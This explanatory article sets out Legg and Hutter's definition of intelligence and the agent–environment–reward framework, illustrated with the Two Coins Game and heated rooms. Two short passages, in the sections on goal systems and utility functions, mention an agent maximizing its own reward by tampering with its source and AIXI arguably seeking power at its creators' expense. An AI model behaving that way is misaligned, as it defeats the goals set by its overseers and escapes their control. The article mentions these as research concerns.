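# Defining intelligence through agents, environments and goals

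## The definition and its three parts

Intelligence has no agreed definition, which causes the most difficulty when the subject is not human. Psychologists can compare people by giving them all the same test, but no single test suits a person, a dog, a fly and a chess program, because they have different senses, different bodies (or none) and different surroundings. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for a definition that would cover every such system. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) states it informally: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

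The agent is the system whose intelligence is being assessed. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, which can be a large, complex world or, as Legg and Hutter note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), something as narrow as a game of tic-tac-toe. The goal is what the agent tries to achieve there. Most of their work went into making these three ideas mathematically precise. The resulting formula gives any agent a single score, called its universal intelligence.

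Ordinary intelligence tests would not work for machines. An IQ score places a person relative to a group, on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter point out that a relative score would mean little for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. Some tests also include memory and arithmetic tasks, which people once considered hallmarks of human intelligence but which are trivial for any computer.

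Researchers still build on the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence, takes inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score to characterise both. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists the definition first among five established ones.

### Where the sentence comes from

Legg and Hutter arrived at their wording by looking for what recurred in existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some 70 of these, from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. For example, the psychologist W. F. Dearborn described intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests are still in use, described it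 as an individual's ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment".

All three describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, whether a problem, a situation or an environment. Dearborn's "profit" and Wechsler's "purposefully" both imply an aim, although neither man specifies it, and people's aims differ. "Learn" and "new" imply that the individual does not fully know the situation beforehand, so it has to cope with a range of settings that nobody could wholly anticipate, not just one familiar setting. Together, these features give an agent, goals and a wide range of environments. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) gives an earlier version of the definition, with "general ability" instead of "ability". Dropping "general" makes little difference, since the range of environments already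 implies generality.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave reasoning, planning and abstract thought out of their definition, though many of the definitions it draws on include them, as does a statement signed by 52 experts. In their view, intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and a machine might produce the same effect by means that humans lack. They also think that some older definitions only move the problem elsewhere. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" leaves the reader to define abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon's definition partly equates intelligence with the possession of knowledge, which might make a library count as intelligent.

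This derivation gives the definition less support than it may seem to at first. Legg and Hutter build their case in *Universal Intelligence* on ten definitions that they say take a similar perspective, so the agreement among them is unsurprising. Their larger collection includes definitions that fit less well, such as L. L. Thurstone's, which is based on the capacity to inhibit an instinctive reaction. In 2006 Legg and Hutter expected some researchers to object and claimed only that their definition was "fairly mainstream".

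The most anyone can claim for a definition of this kind may be that it is satisfactory. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when an exact concept replaces a vague everyday one, we can ask whether the replacement is satisfactory but not whether it is correct. His criteria were similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning usefulness for stating general laws. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, for example, their concept of fish became less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful. Chen applies the criteria to six families of definition and favours a different one, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. So people can accept Carnap's criteria without settling on Legg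 and Hutter's definition.

Definitions also differ on whether intelligence includes efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider the mention of resources either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if nature limits computation, every agent faces those limits anyway. If some new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would rate a rat with human-level abilities as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

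Efficiency in learning is harder to set aside. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence depends on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not on how many it already has. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adopts Legg and Hutter's formulation and adds Chollet's emphasis. The two positions are closer than they look, because Legg and Hutter also conclude that intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem permits. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on the time allowed. Solving a hard problem at once may show only experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers. Their score therefore reflects how fast an agent learns from what it has seen, but ignores how much computation it uses.

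### A game with two coins

Legg and Hutter introduce their vocabulary with the Two Coins Game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The game then repeats with two new coins.

The player is the agent, and the environment is the system that produces the coins, tosses them and pays out. The agent sends the environment a signal called an action, here the guess. The environment sends back a percept (Legg and Hutter write "perception"), which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation carries information, here the way the coins fell. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, here one dollar or nothing.

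A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on everything that has happened so far. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and no other policy does better when the coins are fair, because one head is the most likely result. A more careful player might count the heads and switch to 0 or 2 if the coins seem biased. The framework does not specify how a player gets its policy or what the player is made of.

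This vocabulary belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the field as the study of learning what to do in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. In supervised learning, a supervisor provides examples with the right answers attached, and the system extends the pattern to new cases. A reinforcement learner isn't given the right answers, so it has to try actions and see what results they bring. Those results may come late. A chess move, for example, can decide a game that ends much later. Sutton and Barto treat trial and error and delayed reward as the field's two most important distinguishing features. The Two Coins Game is easy in both respects, because the player sees how the coins fell whatever the guess was, and no guess affects a later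 toss.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, has the same structure under other names. The agent is the controller, the environment is the plant (the engineers' word for the system under control), and the action is the control signal. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a controller that adjusts a petroleum refinery in real time, trading off yield, cost and quality. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, uses "agent", "environment" and "action" because more readers understand them. Legg and Hutter don't claim that the structure is new. They are interested in the fact that it follows almost directly from the psychologists' definitions. The one difficulty was how to represent success, which they solved with the reward signal.

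### Why the definition needs all three

Removing the parts from the game one at a time is the easiest way to see what each contributes to the definition.

An agent shows its ability only through how it responds to what it receives, so signals have to pass both ways between the agent and its environment. If the player never saw the coins and the guesses never reached the table, nobody could tell how capable the player was.

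If we restore the signals and remove the prize, the player can still guess, but no guess counts as better than another. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They therefore confine themselves to intelligence that can be observed and has practical consequences. This limits the subject but does not refute the view that intelligence could be purely contemplative.

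The third part, the range of environments, is the easiest to overlook. If the coins are always fair, always guessing 1 works as well as anything a human can do. A player who keeps count does better only when the coins differ from game to game and are sometimes biased enough to make two heads, or none, the most likely result. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would likewise rank above nearly every human if chess were the only environment that counted. But Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

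Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent may not be the best possible in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. A specialist can outperform it within that specialty. The phrase "a wide range" also doesn't specify which environments to include or how much each should count. The formula for universal intelligence includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is bounded, and it gives simpler environments more weight.

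The definition covers only how well an agent performs, but some critics think intelligence depends on what goes on inside it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for an intelligent conversationalist by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would not care how it did so. The disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should mean. Legg and Hutter want a name for an ability that engineers might build, and Block's example is an objection to their definition only if one holds that the word also describes the process behind the performance.

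### A definition is not a test

Legg and Hutter's definition describes what intelligence is, but it doesn't provide a procedure for testing how intelligent a given machine is. They have to keep the definition separate from a test because their formula contains a quantity that no computer program can calculate exactly.

Legg and Hutter defend this by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, an idea that Per Martin-Löf made precise. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run many statistical checks instead, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a deeper pattern that the checks missed. If randomness were defined as passing those particular checks, somebody could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still passes them all, and we would have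 to call it random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept in its strongest form and accept that tests only approximate it.

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This is fairly reasonable for people, since a person who does well on the tests usually does well at other demanding tasks. The same need not be true of a computer. Legg and Hutter describe a machine that is only a bundle of separate programs, one for number sequences, one for patterns of shapes and one for verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. It would be intelligent by Boring's definition, but by Legg and Hutter's it has only done well in a handful of environments.

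The comparison is weak in one respect. Martin-Löf's definition is respected partly because different approaches lead to it: the sequences without significant regularity are also the ones that no program can significantly compress. Definitions of intelligence have not converged in this way, so when a test result is disappointing, people can always ask whether the test or the definition is at fault. Chen, who wants to compare people with AI systems now, criticizes most existing definitions as impractical to test. Legg and Hutter also included the possibility of an effective test in their list of what a definition of intelligence should ideally offer, but in 2007 they left developing one to future research.

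## The signals that pass between agent and environment

To turn their definition into mathematics, Legg and Hutter first fix what the agent and the environment can send each other. The agent chooses each action from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment sends back percepts from another finite set, each pairing an observation with a reward. In one of their examples, the possible percepts are (cold, 0), (warm, 1) and (hot, 0.3). Every reward is a fraction from 0 to 1.

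A finite set of actions or observations can still be very large. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes an agent that uses the web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and its observations are the pixels on the screen.

The two sides take turns, and the environment goes first. Everything they have sent so far makes up the history:

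o₁r₁ a₁ o₂r₂ a₂ o₃r₃ a₃ …

Here o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action, and the subscript gives the cycle number. Legg and Hutter do not consider it a serious restriction that the agent and environment take turns, or that the environment moves first.

Formally, the agent is just its policy, π. For every possible history, π gives the probability of each next action. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₂ in the second cycle, given the history to the right of the bar. An agent that never acts at random gives probability 1 to a single action after each history. The agent could be a computer program, a function that no program can compute, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

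The environment is a function of the same kind, μ, which gives the probability of each next percept after each history. For example, μ(o₃r₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂) is the probability of the third percept given all that came before. For any history, the probabilities of the possible next percepts must add up to 1.

Neither function alone determines how likely a course of events is, because μ leaves the actions open and π leaves the percepts open. Multiplying them together in turn gives the probability of a complete history of n cycles:

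P(o₁r₁a₁ … oₙrₙaₙ) = μ(o₁r₁) × π(a₁ | o₁r₁) × μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) × … × μ(oₙrₙ | o₁r₁a₁ … aₙ₋₁) × π(aₙ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₙrₙ)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) calls the result the history distribution. A policy's expected reward in an environment is the average reward over this distribution.

An earlier paper by Hutter, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), gives a more mechanical picture for the case where nothing happens by chance. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They communicate only through two shared tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each also has private tapes.

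### The Two Coins Game in full

The Two Coins Game has three actions, one for each number of heads the agent can guess, and six possible percepts, because each number of heads can come with a reward of 0 or 1 dollar. The guess determines which result earns the dollar but doesn't affect how the coins land. Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head.

| Guess | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | Expected reward |
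|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 | 1/4 |

Any other percept, such as one head with a reward of 1 after a guess of 0, has probability 0. (The formula in Legg and Hutter's paper differs from the table because it mistakenly gives each losing result the combined probability of both losing results. Its probabilities therefore sum to 7/4 after a guess of 0 or 2 and to 3/2 after a guess of 1.) The environment moves first, so the game also needs a percept before the first guess, which can be any fixed signal.

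If a player always guesses 1, the probability of the history "guess 1, see one head, guess 1, see two heads" is 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8. The factors of 1 are the probabilities of the player's guesses. If a player instead picks every guess at random, with probability 1/3 each, the same history has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/72.

With fair coins, the earlier rounds do not help the player predict the next toss. They become useful when the environment has a lasting feature that the player cannot see. Suppose a casino runs the game at many tables, one table in ten uses two-headed coins, and the player sits down at a random table. In the first round, the probability of two heads is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.325, and the probability of one head is 9/10 × 1/2 = 0.45, so the best guess is 1.

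If two heads come up, the player can revise the odds with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The chance that the coins are two-headed rises from 10 per cent to 0.1/0.325, or about 31 per cent. In the next round, the probability of two heads is about 0.48 and that of one head is about 0.35, so the best guess is now 2. A single tail in any round proves that the coins are fair, and the best guess is 1 from then on.

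### What each signal is for

An agent that cannot act has no effect on its percepts, so the only skill left to it is prediction, as in forecasting the weather. The Two Coins Game comes close to this, whereas in chess every move changes the positions that the player will face later.

Without observations, the agent has only its rewards to learn from. A casino player who can't see the coins, guesses 1 and loses learns only that the coins did not show exactly one head. The chance that the coins are two-headed rises only to about 18 per cent, so 1 is still the best guess for the next round, whereas a player who saw two heads would already have switched. The player who can't see the coins would learn more by guessing 2, because losing would prove that the coins are fair. This player therefore has to weigh the guess that is more likely to win now against the more informative one, which researchers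 call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A player who sees every toss doesn't face this trade-off, because all guesses are equally informative.

An agent cannot work out the goal from observations alone. If the casino paid for wrong guesses instead of right ones, the tosses would look the same. Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal to tell such games apart because it works even for an agent without language. Some later versions of the loop have no separate reward signal. In Dong and colleagues' version, the environment sends only observations, and a function written by the agent's designer computes the reward from them and the history.

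### What the agent sees and what it has to remember

In the general loop, both π and μ can depend on everything that has happened so far. Most reinforcement learning research assumes a simpler environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the usual types, which differ in how much the agent can see of the environment's current condition, or state, and therefore in how much the agent has to remember.

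The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates. Playing a machine does not change it, and the gambler sees only the payout, so the gambler only has to track how well each machine has paid. In a contextual bandit, the agent also receives relevant information before it acts. For example, an advertising system chooses an advertisement based on the web page somebody is reading. The choice affects whether the reader clicks, but in this model it does not affect which page comes next.

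In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Backgammon against an opponent with fixed habits is an example, since the best move depends on the board and the dice, not on how the game got there. An agent that already knows the rules of such a process can act optimally without remembering what happened earlier.

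In a partially observable Markov decision process, the environment still has a state of this kind, but the agent sees only part of it, perhaps with errors. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The agent may see a door in many different places, each of which calls for a different move, so it has to combine what it sees now with what it saw earlier. The casino game is also partially observable, because the player can't see which kind of coins the table uses. Ideally, the agent remembers a belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. The player's 31 per cent is a simple belief state. In larger problems the calculation quickly becomes impractical, and Murphy describes computing the belief state and the best policy as "wildly intractable".

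Legg and Hutter's case is the most general, because it doesn't assume that the environment has a state. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) notes that this kind of environment includes both types of Markov decision process as special cases. However, the agent has no guarantee that it can safely forget anything, because, as Leike observes, no summary of the past simpler than the full history is sufficient in the general problem.

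Murphy points out that any environment is formally Markov if the whole history is treated as the state. This is little help to a learner, because the history gets longer in every cycle, so the agent is never in the same state twice and has no earlier visit to learn from. Hutter noted in 2000 that even single percepts, when they are as rich as video images, usually occur only once in the agent's lifetime.

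### Agent state

A real agent has limited memory and limited time for each decision, so it can't store the whole history and reread it before every action. Dong and colleagues use the term agent state for what it keeps. After each cycle, the agent computes its new state from the old state, its last action, the new observation and sometimes a random number.

After the first toss, the casino player only has to remember whether a tail has appeared. For programs that play Atari video games, the state may consist of the last four frames and the latest action (Sutton, 2022, *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*). Sutton calls such a summary the "subjective state" because it depends on what the agent has seen and done and may not match how the world works.

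Dong and colleagues divide the agent state into three parts. The aleatoric state describes the agent's current situation. The epistemic state holds what the agent has learned about the environment. The algorithmic state holds anything else the program needs, such as the reading of an internal clock. If a robot were in a maze, its estimate of its position would belong to the aleatoric state and its map to the epistemic state. The division also explains why an agent in a Markov decision process usually needs a memory. The agent can see its current situation, but unless it knows the rules from the start, it has to store what it learns about them.

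The choice of aleatoric state matters most when the environment is far more complicated than the agent. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one time step and costs the station 50 cents, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing in each step. Slow service also damages the station's reputation, so the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns 50 cents per step.

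The agent's aleatoric state records only whether a customer is present, so it omits the station's reputation. The agent learns by an optimistic form of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. The optimistic form tends to overrate actions the agent has seldom tried, so the agent eventually tries them.

Dong and colleagues compared the Q-learning agent with two simpler agents that also started with slow service. One estimated the arrival rate and assumed it would stay fixed. The other tried small amounts of fast service to see whether income rose. Neither ever gave up slow service. The second agent probably kept it because one slow job in a dozen is enough to spoil the station's reputation, so a little fast service brings in few extra customers. The Q-learning agent eventually did better than slow service, even though its state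 contained no record of the reputation that drove arrivals.

They also proved that the time this agent needs to learn depends on how many aleatoric states it has and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on how complex the environment is. However, its performance may fall permanently short, by an amount that depends on how much distortion its aleatoric state introduces. An agent that treats two histories as the same when they call for different actions cannot fully make up for this with more experience. The result therefore guarantees some competence in any environment, but may guarantee very little where the state leaves out something important.

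### The missing model of the agent

Bandits and both types of Markov decision process are models of the environment. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field has a standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but none of the agent. Q-learning, which someone might suggest, is only one of the many procedures an agent could follow.

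The Markov decision process covers a broad family of problems and still supports general theorems. For example, every such process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to find general laws of this kind for agents, if any exist. They argue that without a shared model, researchers struggle even to define the difference between an agent that uses a model of its environment and one that does not.

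The function π can be seen as a model of the agent, and similar functions have been proposed before, but it covers every conceivable agent only because it assumes nothing about any of them. This suited Legg and Hutter, who wanted to be able to score any system. It is less useful for finding laws about agents, because π does not even separate agents from environments. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. In Legg and Hutter's version, the main difference between the two is that only the agent receives rewards.

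Some proposals describe an agent's internal components. In 2022, Sutton proposed a "common model" with four. Perception turns the stream of observations and actions into the subjective state. A reactive policy chooses an action from that state. A value function estimates how much reward will follow, and a transition model predicts what state each action would lead to, so that the agent can plan. Sutton kept to components that are familiar across several disciplines, including psychology, economics and control theory, and acknowledges that the model leaves out exploration and curiosity. The model plausibly describes a capable agent, but Legg and Hutter's definition also has to cover the player who always guesses 1, who doesn't need most of these components.

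Abel, Bowling and colleagues try to define an agent without looking inside it, using two quantities from information theory. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future observations, and plasticity measures how much its observations can influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment, and that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This would exclude machines whose output never depends on their input, and also the player who always guesses 1, whom Legg and Hutter would score like any other.

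Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look to biology for the missing theory. They want to base an account of agency on thermodynamic theories of how life began, and they recommend developing it within the field of artificial life. So far this is a research programme, without a model to compare with the Markov decision process.

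*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest formal counterpart so far. It starts from an established way to build the smallest adequate model of an environment, which treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about future observations, whatever the agent does next. It then applies the same method to the agent, treating two histories as the same agent state if the agent would act in the same way after both, whatever it observes next.

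The casino game shows how different the two models can be. A player who makes the best guess each time has only two states in this sense, "no tail so far" and "a tail has appeared". The environment has infinitely many, because each further round of two heads raises the chance that the coins are two-headed, from 31 to 64 and then 88 per cent, which changes the prediction for the next toss. Baltieri and colleagues give a similar example, in which a controller with three memory states is coupled to an environment that needs infinitely many.

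Their construction works for any policy and gives researchers a precise way to ask how much of its past an agent uses. It does not provide the general laws that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan hope for, because it treats agents and environments alike and makes no assumption about what agents have in common.

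## How the environment tells the agent its goal

The simplest way to give an agent a goal is to build it in, as programmers do when they write a chess program. But a built-in goal limits the agent to that goal, and Legg and Hutter wanted to give the same agent many different ones. People usually give each other new goals by explaining them, but that takes language, which is too much to assume of agents in general. Legg and Hutter point out that explanations don't work very well even on a dog or a cat.

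Their solution borrows from both. They use the reward signal, whose meaning is as simple as possible, and give every agent the goal of getting as much reward as it can. What earns the reward depends on the environment, and the agent has to find that out. In a narrow sense, then, the goal never changes. In a broad sense it is flexible, because the environment might reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Animal trainers rely on the same arrangement. A dog may only want treats, but the trainer can get it to sit, fetch or roll over by choosing when to hand them out. (Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the much stronger claim that every goal fits this pattern.)

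Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of using rewards to convey a goal, which psychologists know from testing animals. An animal that does badly may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may never have worked out what the experimenter wanted. Tests that use rewards measure both abilities at once, so their results need careful interpretation.

### Two rooms with the same heater

Because the rewards come from the environment, a full description of the environment also describes the task. Legg and Hutter conclude that setting a particular test only requires specifying an environment.

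Suppose two rooms can each be cold, warm or hot, and both start cold. In each cycle the agent observes the temperature and either heats the room by one level or cools it by one level. Heating a hot room or cooling a cold one has no effect. One room is a living room, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each cycle the room is warm, 0.3 if it is hot and 0 if it is cold. The other is a sauna, where the agent receives 1 if the room is hot, 0.3 if it is warm and 0 if it is cold.

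The table compares two policies over the first six percepts.

| Policy | Temperatures | Total reward in the living room | Total reward in the sauna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | cold, warm, hot, hot, hot, hot | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Cool when hot, otherwise heat | cold, warm, hot, warm, hot, warm | 3.6 | 2.9 |

In the sauna, the best policy is to always heat. In the living room, the agent cannot keep the temperature at warm, so the best it can do is return to warm every second cycle, going through hot in between because hot gives more reward than cold. The two policies differ only in what the agent does when the room is hot.

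The rooms have identical dynamics, so the same actions always lead to the same temperatures in both. They still count as two environments because μ covers rewards as well as observations. Heating the room when it is cold produces the percept (warm, 1) in the living room and (warm, 0.3) in the sauna.

An agent that ignores its rewards cannot do its best in both rooms. A warm cycle and a hot cycle each give a combined reward of 1.3 across the two rooms, and the first cycle is always cold, so such an agent can total at most 5 × 1.3 = 6.5. An agent that heats each room until it is hot, compares the rewards for warm and hot, and then picks the better policy gets 3.6 + 4.3 = 7.9.

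This agent learns its goal the same way it learns how the heater works. Hutter observed in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) that, except in special cases, we know neither the goal nor the environment in advance. His theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer could run exactly, handles both unknowns together. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI treats all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses and revises their probabilities with each percept. A single reward gives an agent only partial information about its task. After one warm cycle in the sauna, for example, an agent knows that warm gives a reward of 0.3 but doesn't know that hot gives more.

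### A separate goal system

In their reply to critics, Legg and Hutter concede that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. The laws of physics determine how a heater warms a room, for example, but they don't assign a reward of 0.3 to the result. In humans the interpretation is internal, as when somebody touches something hot and feels pain. Rewards can't be entirely under the agent's control, however, because the agent could then give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the framework meaningless. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human equivalent of an agent maximizing its own reward in this way may be taking drugs.

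They think a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. In the example, the goal system would be a thermometer with a list of payments. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter fold it into the environment. This does no harm in an artificial test, where the tester designs the dynamics and the payments anyway. It matters more for an animal or a robot out in the world, because a complete physical description of its surroundings would leave open what counts as success. (It also matters if the agent can interfere with the goal system.)

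Some researchers separate the environment from the task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study based on more than 2,000 publications about reinforcement learning environments, uses "environment" only for the possible states, the available actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next. The "task" consists of the rewards, the starting conditions, the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count) and the point at which an episode ends. One maze can then have several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The task of grasping a cup can also stay the same while the friction, and therefore the environment, changes. Under this definition, the living room and the sauna are one environment with two tasks.

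Separating the task from the environment hardly changes the mathematics, since the two together make up an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense. The separation is useful mainly for working out why an agent failed. If an agent does well in the living room and badly in the sauna, it can evidently work the heater, so its difficulty is with the goal. Luo and colleagues use this distinction to separate benchmarks that test whether an agent can master complex dynamics from those with complex objectives.

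It also lets a tester decide how much each goal should count. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a variant of Legg and Hutter's measure that he calls pragmatic general intelligence. It weights each goal according to the environment, so keeping a room very hot could count for a lot in a sauna and for nothing in a library. The drawback is that somebody has to choose and defend these weights.

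### A critic inside the organism

Reinforcement learning researchers often call the source of rewards a critic and usually picture it as part of the outside world. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) argues that this is misleading for animals, whose reward signals always arise within the animal, for example in its dopamine system. The paper therefore divides the organism into a learner and an internal environment that contains the critic. Because the critic is outside the learner, the learner cannot give itself rewards at will.

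To study what sort of critic evolution would favour, Singh and colleagues distinguish between the reward function, from which an animal learns during its life, and the fitness function, which measures the animal's evolutionary success over that life. They call a reward function optimal if it leads to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. To find such functions, they ran two simulations in a grid world of 36 squares, with agents that used Q-learning.

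In the first simulation, food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one simulated life to the next. An agent gained a point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry, and eating stopped its hunger for only one step. Drinking did not itself add fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, its thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

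The most obvious critic, which gives a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and nothing otherwise, did very poorly. A critic that could also penalise hunger did better, but many others beat it, and all of those gave a hungry agent a lower reward if it was also thirsty. The best critic gave −0.05 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to one that was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 to one that was not hungry. If the critic made relief from thirst too rewarding, the agents did not eat often enough.

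In the second simulation, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents whose rewards depended only on hunger still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Singh and colleagues see the box-opening as a simple form of play and exploration.

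These worlds are small and the lists of candidate critics are short, so the results show what evolution could favour, not what it did favour in any real animal. The better critics' advantage also depends on the learner's limits, because Q-learning, given enough time, finds the best policy for whatever rewards it receives. A penalty for thirst probably helps because it steers the agent towards water long before it could have learned from food alone why water matters.

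Legg and Hutter's framework assumes that an agent learns from the same number that others use to judge it. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the agents learned from internal rewards, but the researchers judged them by their fitness. Legg and Hutter's measure still works for these agents if the tester takes fitness as the reward from the environment and treats the critic, which produces the internal rewards, as part of the agent. If the tester added up the internal rewards instead, an agent could look more intelligent than another that behaved identically, just because its critic gave higher rewards.

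### Utility functions and visible goals

A more radical change is to drop the reward signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the environment sends only observations, and the agent has a utility function that gives every possible history a number from 0 to 1. AIXI is then the special case in which the utility comes from a reward.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop the mathematics of such agents in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly for safety reasons. They note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards those creators chose, so it makes sense to study agents whose ultimate goals people can specify directly.

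Their work also shows that adding up rewards determines the value of an interaction that ends early. In one example, an agent can repeatedly choose action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by a half, the second by a quarter and so on, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. This calculation assumes that nothing counts for or against the agent after the interaction ends. With a general utility function, the designer may have to decide what an interaction that ends early is worth.

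The main problem with using utility functions to measure intelligence is that the agent needs some way to find out which function applies, since an agent with only a built-in function has only one goal. Legg and Hutter started from this same problem. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, an online forum post, argues that their measure can accommodate general utility functions as easily as rewards. That is true of the formula, but it doesn't give the agent a way to find out its goal.

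Another forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests averaging over many utility functions and giving simpler ones more weight, so that testers do not need to know the agent's own utility function. But an agent built to heat saunas would score lower in the living room for doing what its designers intended. An agent with no information about the current goal could do no better than one that ignores its rewards, which can get at most 6.5 in the two rooms instead of 7.9. One reply to the post adds that preferences concern states of the world, which an agent often cannot fully observe. For example, people who want a warm room do not just want a thermometer that reads "warm". If the thermometer is stuck, a utility function over actions and observations gives the same value whether the room is warm or not.

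Designers can also keep the rewards and show the agent its goal, an approach known as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a standard version. Each episode starts with a randomly chosen state and goal. The goal stays fixed throughout the episode, and the agent receives it with the state at every step. Each goal has its own reward function. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) also includes in its definition of a goal a rule that sets the timescale for achieving it.

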